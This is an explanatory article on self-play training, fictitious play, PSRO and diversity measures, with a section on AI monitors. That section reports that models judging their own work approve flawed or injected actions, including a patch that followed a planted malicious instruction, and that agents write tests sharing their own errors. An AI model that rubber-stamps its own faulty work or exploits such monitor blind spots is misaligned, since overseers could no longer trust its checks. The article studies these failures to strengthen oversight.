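# Population diversity as a safeguard in self-play training and multi-model oversight

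## Why copies of one system share weaknesses, and how variety might help

Population diversity, in AI training and oversight, means using several different models instead of several copies of one. In training, an agent learns by competing against many different opponents as well as itself. In oversight, several different models check another model's work and flag apparent problems. Both practices are meant to expose weaknesses that copies of one system share, which adding more copies would not reveal.

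The worry matters because self-play training otherwise works so well. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits the method with play beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. A program that strong can still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

### Policies, payoffs and exploitability

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its actions. The agent may always take the same action in a given situation, or it may choose among several with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Self-play trains an agent by having it play against itself or its earlier versions. Much of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

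Rock-paper-scissors is a small example. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

No choice here is best overall, because paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and yet rock beats scissors. This circular pattern is called non-transitivity.

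A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two players who each choose rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 are in equilibrium, because if only one of them switches strategy, wins, draws and losses stay equally likely and the average payoff stays at 0. The average payoff under perfect play, here 0, is called the value of the game.

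Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) calculate it as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against the opponent's best response. "Always rock" earns −1 against paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the worst possible. The even mixture earns 0 against everything, so its exploitability is 0. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 1/4, because "always paper" wins half the games against this player and loses a quarter. Some learning algorithms can produce only deterministic policies, and *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that in rock-paper-scissors every such policy is maximally exploitable.

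A policy's average performance, its score over the opponents it meets, can differ widely from its worst-case performance, its score against a best response. The even mixture only draws with "always rock", so the two look equal in a match. Timbers and colleagues found a less artificial case in Leduc poker, a tiny poker game used in research. A program very close to equilibrium beat an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), but it won only about 30% of what a best response could have won. The losing agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random, which was hard to tell from the match result.

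Exploitability gives the same score to a chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play and to one that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the amount of training an opponent needs to find the winning line.

### What an agent learns from playing itself

Reinforcement learning makes choices that led to wins more likely and choices that led to losses less likely. It can correct a policy only in situations that come up during play. In self-play, both sides follow the same policy or a recent version of it, so the situations that come up are the ones this policy steers into. If the policy misjudges some class of positions and never steers an opponent into them, the misjudgement doesn't affect the result of any game, and training doesn't correct it. The score doesn't reveal the weakness either,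 because in a symmetric zero-sum game every policy averages 0 against an exact copy of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, this is true both of always playing rock and of playing each move with equal probability.

In a very small game such as rock-paper-scissors, random exploration soon finds the weakness in a strategy. A learner that plays rock will at some point try paper, win, and switch. Then scissors starts to win, and then rock again, so learning goes in a circle. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a proof that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where both players see everything. With hidden information, as in poker, self-play can cycle and leave policies that are easy to exploit.

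The convergence guarantee for Go is weaker in practice than in theory. Czempin and Gleave (2022) note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that convergence depends on the learner eventually reaching a best response. A neural network may instead settle on a policy that no small change improves, or may be unable to represent the best response.

Timbers and colleagues saw something similar in a Go agent they had trained by self-play. They froze the agent and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent learned to pass only once the board was almost full. The agent, whose network predicted a certain win, passed as well, which ended the game, and it lost under the scoring rules most Go software uses. The team's best guess is that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that passing there loses. Human players would have removed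 the dead stones and given the agent the win, so this exploit depends heavily on the scoring convention. The later defeat of KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, does not, because the attacker captured its stones outright. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that self-play contributed to that weakness too, because playing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

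Even non-hostile opponents can reveal how narrow such training is. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents together in several separate runs under identical conditions, then paired agents from different runs. In one version of Laser Tag, a grid game in which players tag each other with light beams, agents lost an average of 34.2% of their reward when playing with partners from other runs. Agents had no such loss in two other games, presumably because those games required little coordination.

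### A model that its own copy checks

A monitor is a model that inspects a model's outputs or actions and flags bad ones. A miss is a bad action that the monitor fails to flag, and a false alarm is a good action that it flags. Often a model monitors its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that write code and then review their own request to merge it into a project.

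The difficulty resembles the one in self-play. If a model makes a mistake because it misread the task, its copy is likely to misread the task in the same way and to find the mistake correct. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined agents that write engineering simulations and test them before submission. They collected 249 runs in which the submitted code was wrong. In 71 of these, or 28.5%, the agent's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its code. Kimi K3, a language model, misinterpreted a material parameter in one task and used the same misinterpretation to work out what the tests should expect. Its own tests passed, while four of five independent checks failed. (Language models did the sorting of failures into categories, so the share is approximate.)

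Part of this leniency may come from the setting rather than from shared error. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same action either as part of the model's own earlier turn in a conversation or as material from the user in a fresh conversation. Across ten models, ratings tended to be more favourable when the action appeared in the model's own turn. In one test, this placement made a model five times more likely to approve a code patch that had followed a planted malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the action had little effect. A developer can remove much of this bias simply by opening a new conversation for the review.

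Starting a new conversation does not remove shared errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the question again helped little, since it made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. These models were small and medical images seem to be unusually hard to verify, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger systems.

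Such errors can also become permanent. When Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the model over five rounds of self-correction, between 66.9% and 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same danger in training, where a system that learns from outputs a verifier has accepted is trained to repeat every mistake the verifier missed.

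### Two claims and their common premise

A population is the set of opponents, defenders or monitors that a developer uses together in training or oversight. The case for varied populations consists of two claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

An agent trained against varied opponents may have fewer exploitable weaknesses than one trained against itself. Czempin and Gleave argue that self-play makes an agent robust against itself, whereas enough different opponents force it to cope with a wide range of strategies. Varied monitors may also have a lower joint miss rate than copies of one monitor, meaning that a smaller share of bad actions gets past every monitor in the group. Varied monitoring tries to catch an agent's bad actions without changing the agent, as varied training does.

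Both claims assume that the members of the population fail on different cases. Research on ensembles, groups of models that vote or average their answers, has long defined diversity this way. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) quotes a definition from 2000: "Two classifiers are diverse if they make different errors on new data points." A class of cases on which every member fails is a shared blind spot. For a monitor, failing means missing a bad action, and a second monitor that misses exactly the same actions adds nothing. For a training opponent, failing means never trying a certain attack. If none of fifty opponents tries it, the agent learns no more about that attack than it would from playing a copy of itself.

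Accuracy scores cannot show whether two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models that are each right half the time may be wrong on completely different questions, so that one of them is always right. If both are wrong on the same half, the pair is no better than either model alone. Researchers therefore measure error correlation, which is how much more often two models fail on the same cases than their separate error rates imply.

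When two different models do better together than either does alone, the gain may not come from their differences. Hamdi and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra write code while Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, and estimated an 88.8% chance that three attempts in a row would all succeed. Working alone in a single pass, Astra reached 68.8% and Fable 79.4%. But the tester worked without seeing the coder's program or conversation, and the pair could revise its work, while the single models could not. The experiment did not test two copies of one model under the same rules, so the results don't show how much the difference between the models contributed.

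### Where variety comes from

Members of a population can differ in several ways:

- random seed, the starting number that fixes a network's initial weights and other chance events in training;
- training history, such as the opponents a model has met or the stage at which its developer saved it;
- objective, the quantity that training rewards;
- architecture, the internal design of the network;
- training data;
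- developer, which usually brings several of the other differences with it.

The differences on this list are in how developers make models. Models made differently can still fail in the same places, and only measurement can show whether they do.

Older work on image classifiers suggests that variety can help. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models and counted the images that only one model in a pair got right. The count was lowest for pairs that differed only in their initial weights. It rose with changes to training settings, then architecture, then objective, and was highest for models trained on different datasets. Combining a standard classifier (76.5% accurate) with a very differently trained one (75.5%) gave 83.4% accuracy. But these were ordinary test images, and nobody was searching for cases on which both models fail.

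The evidence is less favourable for language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models with the same developer or architecture agree more often on wrong answers, and that more accurate models tend to make similar errors even when their developers and architectures differ. In Go, Tseng and colleagues gave an engine a different type of neural network, and it still lost to the same class of attack. Choosing a very different monitor can also mean choosing a weaker one. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* conjectures that a verifier has a large blind spot when it shares failure modes with the model it checks, and treats a gap in ability as a separate cause. A weak monitor may miss an error because the error is too hard for it to detect.

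### Why a defence needs a fresh attacker

Exploitability is measured against the best possible opponent, which nobody can compute exactly in a game like Go, with roughly 10^170 decision points. Researchers approximate that opponent by freezing the finished agent, called the victim, and training a new policy to beat it. Freezing the victim turns the game into an ordinary one-player learning problem. The new policy, called an adversarial policy, is rewarded only for beating the victim and is often weak against other opponents.

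A fresh attacker is an adversary trained against the finished, defended system and not used in training its defence. A defended agent has already adapted to the attackers it met in training, so its record against them is weak evidence of how it will do against a new one. Czempin and Gleave recall an earlier experiment with simulated robots in which further training against an adversary made the victim robust to that adversary, but repeating the whole attack succeeded again. The extra training may only have moved the weakness. A good score against a large and varied population calls for the same caution, because its members are still familiar opponents. Tseng and colleagues therefore tested their final defended engine by training new attackers against it, which could query the engine's network but not read its weights.

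If a new attacker wins reliably, the weakness exists, but a failure is less conclusive because a learned attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, the attackers trained by Timbers and colleagues achieved between 86% and nearly 100% of what a perfect opponent could gain. In chess, their attacker beat an early version of an agent but failed against later versions. The team attributed these failures to the attacker never winning a game and so having nothing to learn from, which leaves open whether the later versions were sound. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much training the attacker received.

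The equivalent test for monitors is a new search for bad actions that the finished group misses. A fixed set of examples is a weaker test and can mislead even when nobody is attacking. Khullar and colleagues found that self-monitoring often looked adequate on examples written by people or other models, but got worse when the model had to judge an action it had just taken.

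## Fictitious play, or training against the average of past opponents

The simplest population an agent can train against is its own past versions. An agent that responds only to its latest version cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors. In 1951, George W. Brown of the RAND Corporation published an alternative called fictitious play, in which each player responds to everything the opponent has played so far.

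### Brown's procedure

Two players play the same game many times.

1. In the first round, each player chooses any action.
2. Each player counts how often the opponent has played each action.
3. Each player divides these counts by the number of rounds, which turns them into a mixed strategy. An opponent who has played rock once and paper three times becomes a mixture of 1/4 rock and 3/4 paper.
4. Each player plays a best response to that mixture. If several actions are equally good, a tie-breaking rule picks one.
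5. The players add the new actions to the counts and go back to step 3.

Brown's players moved in turn, so one of them responded to a history that already included the other's newest move. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that nearly all later authors have both players move at once.

The table shows ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors with simultaneous moves. Both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they always make the same move and the table applies to both. The third column shows what rock, paper and scissors would each have earned in total against the opponent's past moves. The last column shows the exploitability of a player's average strategy after each round.

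| Round | Past rock, paper, scissors | Total payoff of rock, paper, scissors | Move | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | rock (tie) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −1 | paper | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1, +1, 0 | paper | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2, +1, +1 | paper (tie) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 0 | −3, +1, +2 | scissors | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, +2 | scissors | 0.33 |
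| 7 | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, +2 | scissors | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, +2 | scissors | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1, 3, 4 | +1, −3, +2 | scissors | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 5 | +2, −4, +2 | rock (tie) | 0.20 |

The players still cycle through rock, paper and scissors, but more and more slowly. They play rock once, paper three times and scissors five times, and Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, shows that each later run is two rounds longer than the one before. As the history grows, each move changes the average less, so it takes longer for a different response to become best. After 900 rounds, each player has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the average has an exploitability of about 0.022. Exploitability falls roughly as 2/(3√t), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

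An agent that always plays the best response to its latest version also plays each move a third of the time on average, but this is the right mixture only because the game is symmetric. Suppose a win with rock scores 2 points instead of 1. The equilibrium is then to play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is still the best response to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, so the agent still plays each move a third of the time. An opponent that always plays rock scores an average of 1/3 of a point per game against that mixture. Fictitious play takes the sizes of the payoffs into account, and its average approaches the new equilibrium.

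### What converges, and in which games

Brown conjectured that his procedure solves every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved it. Let A be the matrix of payoffs to the player who chooses the row, and let x and y be the two players' average strategies after t rounds. The distance from equilibrium is

gap = max over rows i of (Ay)ᵢ − min over columns j of (xᵀA)ⱼ.

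The first term is the most anyone could earn against the column player's average strategy. The second is the least the row player's average strategy could earn against any opponent. Their difference is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, and it is zero only when the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Robinson proved that this difference shrinks to zero however the players break ties, and whether they move in turn or at once.

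The proof works up from smaller games to larger ones. If some row or column is never a best response during a long stretch of rounds, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, so the total payoffs drift apart only slowly. If every row and column is a best response at some point in the stretch, all the totals must have been close together recently, which limits how far apart they can be at the end. In both cases the gap between the totals grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap per round goes to zero.

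The theorem applies to the average of play, not to the latest strategy. In round 900 of the example, both players choose scissors with certainty, and an opponent who knew the rule would win that round by playing rock. A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee has to deploy the average, for instance by keeping every version of an agent and picking one at random before each game. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in some games where a range of mixtures is equally good for one player, even the average never converges to a single mixture, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The average still approaches that range, and its exploitability goes to zero.

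Outside zero-sum games, the averages can fail to approach an equilibrium. Shapley gave a counterexample in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). In his game, each player picks a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match, and the second player scores a point if the first player's number is the next one up from the second's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise nobody scores. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number a third of the time.

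Under fictitious play, the players instead cycle through the six pairs of numbers on which somebody scores. Each run of the same pair lasts about 1.47 times as long as the run before, so the latest run always makes up about a third of the history, which is enough to keep shifting the average. In rock-paper-scissors the runs grow much more slowly, and after 900 rounds the latest one makes up less than 7% of the history. Shapley proved that fictitious play fails in this way for a whole class of similar games, regardless of the tie-breaking rule and the exact payoffs. It does converge in some games that are not zero-sum, but an agent's developer can't assume that it will.

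### How fast the average improves

Robinson's proof implies only a very slow rate. If the players have m and n actions, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). If each player has ten actions, the exponent is −1/18, so a tenfold reduction in the gap could take 10^18 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap always shrinks at the rate t^(−1/2), as it does in rock-paper-scissors, in which case a tenfold reduction would take 100 times as many rounds.

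The first counterexample, which Daskalakis and Pan (2014) gave in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, depended on how ties are broken. In their game, both players pick one of n numbers, and the first player wins a point if they match. They showed that breaking every tie in the most harmful way can slow the gap's decline to the rate t^(−1/n). Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that the problem disappears from this game when ties are broken by a fixed order of priority. Karlin could therefore still have been right about any sensible tie-breaking rule.

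Wang ruled this out in 2025 with a game that has ten actions per player and no ties after the first round, in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3). The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play stays in one copy for a long phase, then moves to the next, and returns to the first after play in the other two has undone its progress there. The k-th phase lasts about k² rounds and adds about k to the highest total payoff. After k phases, about t = k³ rounds have passed and the highest total is about k², so the gap is about k²/k³ = 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

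Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended the idea by constructing, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks at the rate t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. With 20 actions the rate is t^(−1/4). With 76 actions it is t^(−1/8), so reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. No single exponent therefore works for all zero-sum games. They verified the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Nobody has yet worked out which games have Karlin's faster rate.

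These games were purpose-built, and fictitious play may converge faster in more typical ones. When Daskalakis and Pan simulated games with random payoffs and random tie-breaking, the results were consistent with Karlin's rate. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts a 1998 result that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at the rate 1/t, so much of the slowness seems to come from playing in separate rounds. Daskalakis and Pan also cite a finding that matters more for the coverage of a population. In some games, the players need exponentially many rounds, relative to the size of the game's description, before they play any action that belongs to an equilibrium, so even a long history can contain no equilibrium actions.

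### Replacing counts with learned networks

Counting actions is practical only in small games. In poker, one "action" in Brown's sense is a complete plan for every situation a player might face, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, kept Brown's two steps but had a computer learn each from sampled games.

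Reinforcement learning against the opponent's fixed average strategy replaces the exact best response, and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) replaces the counts. The agent records the situations it has faced and the actions it chose, then trains a model to imitate that record. This also gives each past version the right weight. A version that always folds at the first bet leaves no examples of later play, so it rightly has no influence on how the average plays after that bet.

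A later extension of Robinson's theorem allows approximate best responses, provided that their shortfall from the optimum shrinks to zero over time. Heinrich and colleagues explain that this might be achievable because the average changes only slightly from round to round, so the previous best response is still nearly best. If it fell short by ε, and the newest strategy enters the average with weight α, its shortfall against the new average is at most ε + α(R − ε), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. With payoffs between −1 and +1, a shortfall of 0.1 and a weight of 1/100, the new shortfall is at most 0.119. In each round, the learner has to make up only this small increase, plus a little more to shrink the shortfall.

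Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, applied fictitious play to neural networks and called the result neural fictitious self-play. Each agent has two networks. The first estimates the value of every action from recent games and plays the best response. The second plays the average strategy, which it learns by imitating a random sample of the first network's choices from the whole history. In Leduc poker, agents played the average strategy in about 90% of games and the best response in the other 10%, because the second network needs new examples of best-response play to imitate.

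In Leduc poker the method reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what exact fictitious play reaches after 1,000 iterations. Sampling randomly from the whole history was essential. When Heinrich and Silver used a window of recent examples instead, learning diverged. They also trained agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, and had a second network record the agents' average play without influencing their training. Neither the DQN agents nor their average approached equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to the agents' experience, which covered only a narrow range of situations. Averaging past play afterwards did not help, because the agents had never trained against the average.

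The evidence from a full-sized game, Limit Texas Hold'em, is weaker because Heinrich and Silver measured only match results, not exploitability. The trained agent lost to the three best programs from a 2014 competition by between 13.6 and 52.1 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750. These results put the agent close to the level of the strongest programs of the time.

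### Strategies the learner never finds

The theory requires the payoff gap between the learned response and a true best response to shrink to zero, which nobody can check in a large game. Random errors may do little harm, however. Heinrich and Silver ran exact fictitious play but added noise to the best-response calculation. At each decision, it had a fixed probability of using the value of a random action instead of the best one. More noise gave worse results, but play kept improving at every noise level they tried.

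A trained network can also make the same error every time. Suppose that rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper, and that the learner never tries it. Fictitious play then converges to one third each of rock, paper and scissors. None of the moves the learner tries can beat this average, so the result is perfect by its own measure. But an opponent who always plays the well wins two-thirds of games on average and loses the rest, a gain of 1/3 per game. More rounds would not correct this, because no past version has played the well.

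A learner can easily try out four moves, but in a large game the missing strategy may be a long sequence of moves that earns a reward only at the end. The learner gets nothing for almost completing the sequence. Timbers and colleagues suspected that their chess attacker faced the same difficulty.

Keeping more of the history does not solve this problem. All past versions of an agent come from one learner, usually with the same architecture, reward and way of exploring, so they differ only in ways that this learner has already explored. Many are weak early versions from which a strong agent learns little. Zhang and colleagues describe a general scheme in which each new policy trains against opponents drawn from a stored population, with probabilities chosen by the developer. Fictitious play gives every past version the same weight. The StarCraft II league favours opponents that the agent still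 loses to, and other methods build a population by repeatedly adding best responses to chosen mixtures of existing policies. Under any of these rules, some learner has to find a strategy before the population can include it.

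## Building a population of opponents and measuring its diversity

Fictitious play weights all past versions of an agent equally. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot and colleagues proposed choosing the weights from match results instead. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds a population one policy at a time. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, usually reinforcement learning.

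### The PSRO procedure

1. Start each player with a single policy, such as one that acts at random.
2. Play every policy of one player against every policy of the other, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a move consists of choosing a policy. Solve this game for a mixture for each player, for example its Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy for each player against the opponent's mixture, keeping the older policies frozen.
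5. Add the new policies to the populations and go back to step 2.

The result is the final mixture, so a developer has to deploy the population with its weights, not just the newest policy.

Other rules for step 3 turn PSRO into older methods. Weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a method that trains each new policy only against the previous one. Weighting policies by the Nash equilibrium gives the double oracle algorithm of 2003, except that PSRO learns approximate best responses.

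If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best response is paper. When the table contains rock and paper, its equilibrium is to play only paper, so the next policy is scissors. The table now contains all three moves, and its equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No move earns more than 0 against this mixture, so the process stops at the exact equilibrium. Fictitious play approaches this mixture gradually.

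With exact best responses, this version of PSRO reaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If neither player's best response improves on the payoff from the table's equilibrium, no strategy in the full game can gain against the two mixtures, so they are an equilibrium of the full game. If a best response gains, it must be new, because no policy already in the table can gain against the table's equilibrium. A finite game has a limited number of policies to add, so the process eventually stops at an equilibrium.

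PSRO may keep finding new best responses until it has added every strategy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors uses all three moves, but in other games PSRO can add many policies that the equilibrium doesn't use. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) proved that in symmetric games, if the population is missing any of the equilibrium's strategies, at least one of the missing strategies does not lose to the current mixture. But the best response to that mixture is generally not one of those missing strategies. In randomly generated games, PSRO still did better than adding strategies at random.

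Each new policy also needs a full training run, and the runs must happen in sequence. McAleer and colleagues reduced the total time by training several policies at once, each against the mixture of those below it. When the lowest policy still in training stops improving, they freeze it and continue training the others. This keeps the guarantee, because every policy finishes its training against a fixed mixture. In Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and roughly 10^50 possible lines of play, the resulting population won 71% of its games against existing programs. But those programs could not beat even intermediate human players, so the result is only modest evidence of strength.

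As with fictitious play, the population can contain only strategies that the learner finds. Another weakness is that equilibrium play may never reach some parts of the game, so policies trained against it learn nothing about those parts. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population at least a small chance of being the opponent.

### The gamescape

Each row of the payoff table is a policy's payoff profile, the list of its results against every opponent in the table. Rock's profile against rock, paper and scissors is (0, −1, +1). Mixing policies averages their profiles, so a player who chooses rock half the time and paper half the time has the profile (1/2, −1/2, 0). *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) defines a population's gamescape as the set of all profiles that mixtures of its policies can produce.

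For rock-paper-scissors, the gamescape is a triangle with one pure move at each corner. Adding a second copy of scissors, or any policy that behaves like a mixture of existing ones, makes the payoff table larger but doesn't change the triangle. In a game where the difference between two skill ratings decides every result, the gamescape is a line. Learning to beat a stronger opponent then improves a policy's results against everyone, so self-play works well.

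Balduzzi and colleagues wanted populations to keep growing after they contain an equilibrium. Suppose a game has a move that always forces a draw. Playing that move is an equilibrium, and PSRO would stop once it found this equilibrium. But an agent that can play only that move can never beat even a weak opponent. A population with a wider range of strategies can exploit opponents' mistakes as well as avoid losing.

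Their measure of this range, effective diversity, counts how much the policies in the table's equilibrium win from one another:

effective diversity = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, 0).

Here pᵢ is the weight of policy i in the equilibrium and Aᵢⱼ is its payoff against policy j. In rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine pairings are wins, each with weight 1/9, so the effective diversity is 1/3. If one policy beats all the others, it has all the weight and the diversity is 0, even if the others lose in different ways.

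To increase this quantity, Balduzzi and colleagues trained each policy in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beats or draws with. The method is meant to remove weaknesses, but they avoided training on weaknesses because this makes policies more alike. A rock player who practises against paper becomes more like scissors, and a paper player who practises against scissors becomes more like rock, so the triangle shrinks. A rock player who practises against scissors instead wins more reliably as rock, and the triangle grows.

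They tested this method, rectified PSRO, on Colonel Blotto and a continuous variant of it. In Colonel Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Given the same number of training runs, rectified PSRO produced populations that beat those from ordinary PSRO, fictitious play and self-play. They compared these populations only with each other and didn't train a new opponent against the winners.

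### A counterexample with a hidden fourth move

McAleer and colleagues found a small game in which rectified PSRO stops too early. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that wins 2/5 of a point against each of the other three.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −2/5 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2/5 |
| X | +2/5 | +2/5 | +2/5 | 0 |

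The only equilibrium is to play X. Starting from rock, rectified PSRO adds paper and then scissors, as ordinary PSRO does, and the equilibrium of the table is one third of each. Rock now trains against an equal mix of scissors and rock, the moves it beats or draws with. Rock scores 1/2 on average against this mix and X scores only 2/5, so the best response is rock again. By symmetry, paper's best response is paper and scissors' is scissors. The population therefore stops growing without adding X, and an opponent who plays X wins 2/5 of a point in every game.

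Ordinary PSRO trains against a mixture of all three moves. Rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 against that mixture and X earns 2/5, so PSRO adds X at once. PSRO would miss X in this game if it ignored weaknesses.

The counterexample is based on the verbal description of the method. Balduzzi and colleagues' pseudocode uses a slightly different objective, which scores a new policy against the whole mixture and counts each loss as 0. Under that objective, X scores 2/5 and rock only 1/3, so an exact best response would find X. The experiments therefore matter too. McAleer and colleagues found that rectified PSRO rarely reached an approximate equilibrium in random games and never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker. They also cite an earlier failure in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game.

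### Diversity as volume

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measures diversity with a tool from physics, the determinantal point process, which randomly selects groups from a set and favours those whose members differ.

Let M be the population's payoff table and L = MMᵀ. Each entry of L multiplies two policies' payoff profiles term by term and adds up the products, so it is large when the profiles are long and point the same way. For any group of policies, the determinant of the matching part of L is the squared volume of the box that has their profiles as its edges. Two identical profiles give a flat box with no volume. The process selects each group with a probability proportional to its determinant, so near-duplicates rarely appear together. The diversity of the population is the average size of the group selected:

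diversity = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹) = Σᵢ λᵢ / (1 + λᵢ).

Here, I is the identity matrix, Tr adds up the diagonal entries, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of L, which measure how far the profiles extend in each independent direction. Each direction adds at most 1 to the total, however far the profiles extend in it.

Counting independent directions would be a cruder measure. If one player chooses rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, adding another who chooses them 98% and 2% of the time can raise the count by one. It barely changes the measure of Perez Nieves and colleagues, because the two players' profiles are almost parallel.

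They applied it to the game with the hidden move. The table gives the score for rock, paper and scissors alone and with each of three possible additions. The last row is an extra case, a move that loses 2/5 of a point to each of the others.

| Population | Eigenvalues of L | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 3, 3, 0 | 1.50 |
| With a second rock | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 1.67 |
| With X | 3, 3, 0.48, 0.48 | 2.15 |
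| With a move that always loses | 3, 3, 0.48, 0.48 | 2.15 |

X adds far more diversity than another rock, so a learner that maximises this score picks X at the point where rectified PSRO stopped. But Perez Nieves and colleagues note that ordinary PSRO also solves this game. The example therefore shows that their measure avoids a fault in rectified PSRO, but it doesn't show that a best response needs a diversity bonus.

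The last row shows that the measure cannot distinguish a move that always wins from one that always loses, because reversing the sign of every result involving the new move leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Perez Nieves and colleagues therefore train each new policy to maximise its payoff plus τ times the population's diversity, where τ sets the importance of diversity. If X were unavailable, a learner with τ above about 0.83 would add the move that always loses rather than a second rock.

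One test of the combination used a table of results among 888 policies from the training of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program. With fewer than 50 policies, it reached lower exploitability than the other methods, which stopped improving because they kept finding strategies they already had. Exploitability here means losses to the best of those 888 policies or a mixture of them, so a StarCraft strategy outside the table could still beat the population.

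### Different behaviour and different results

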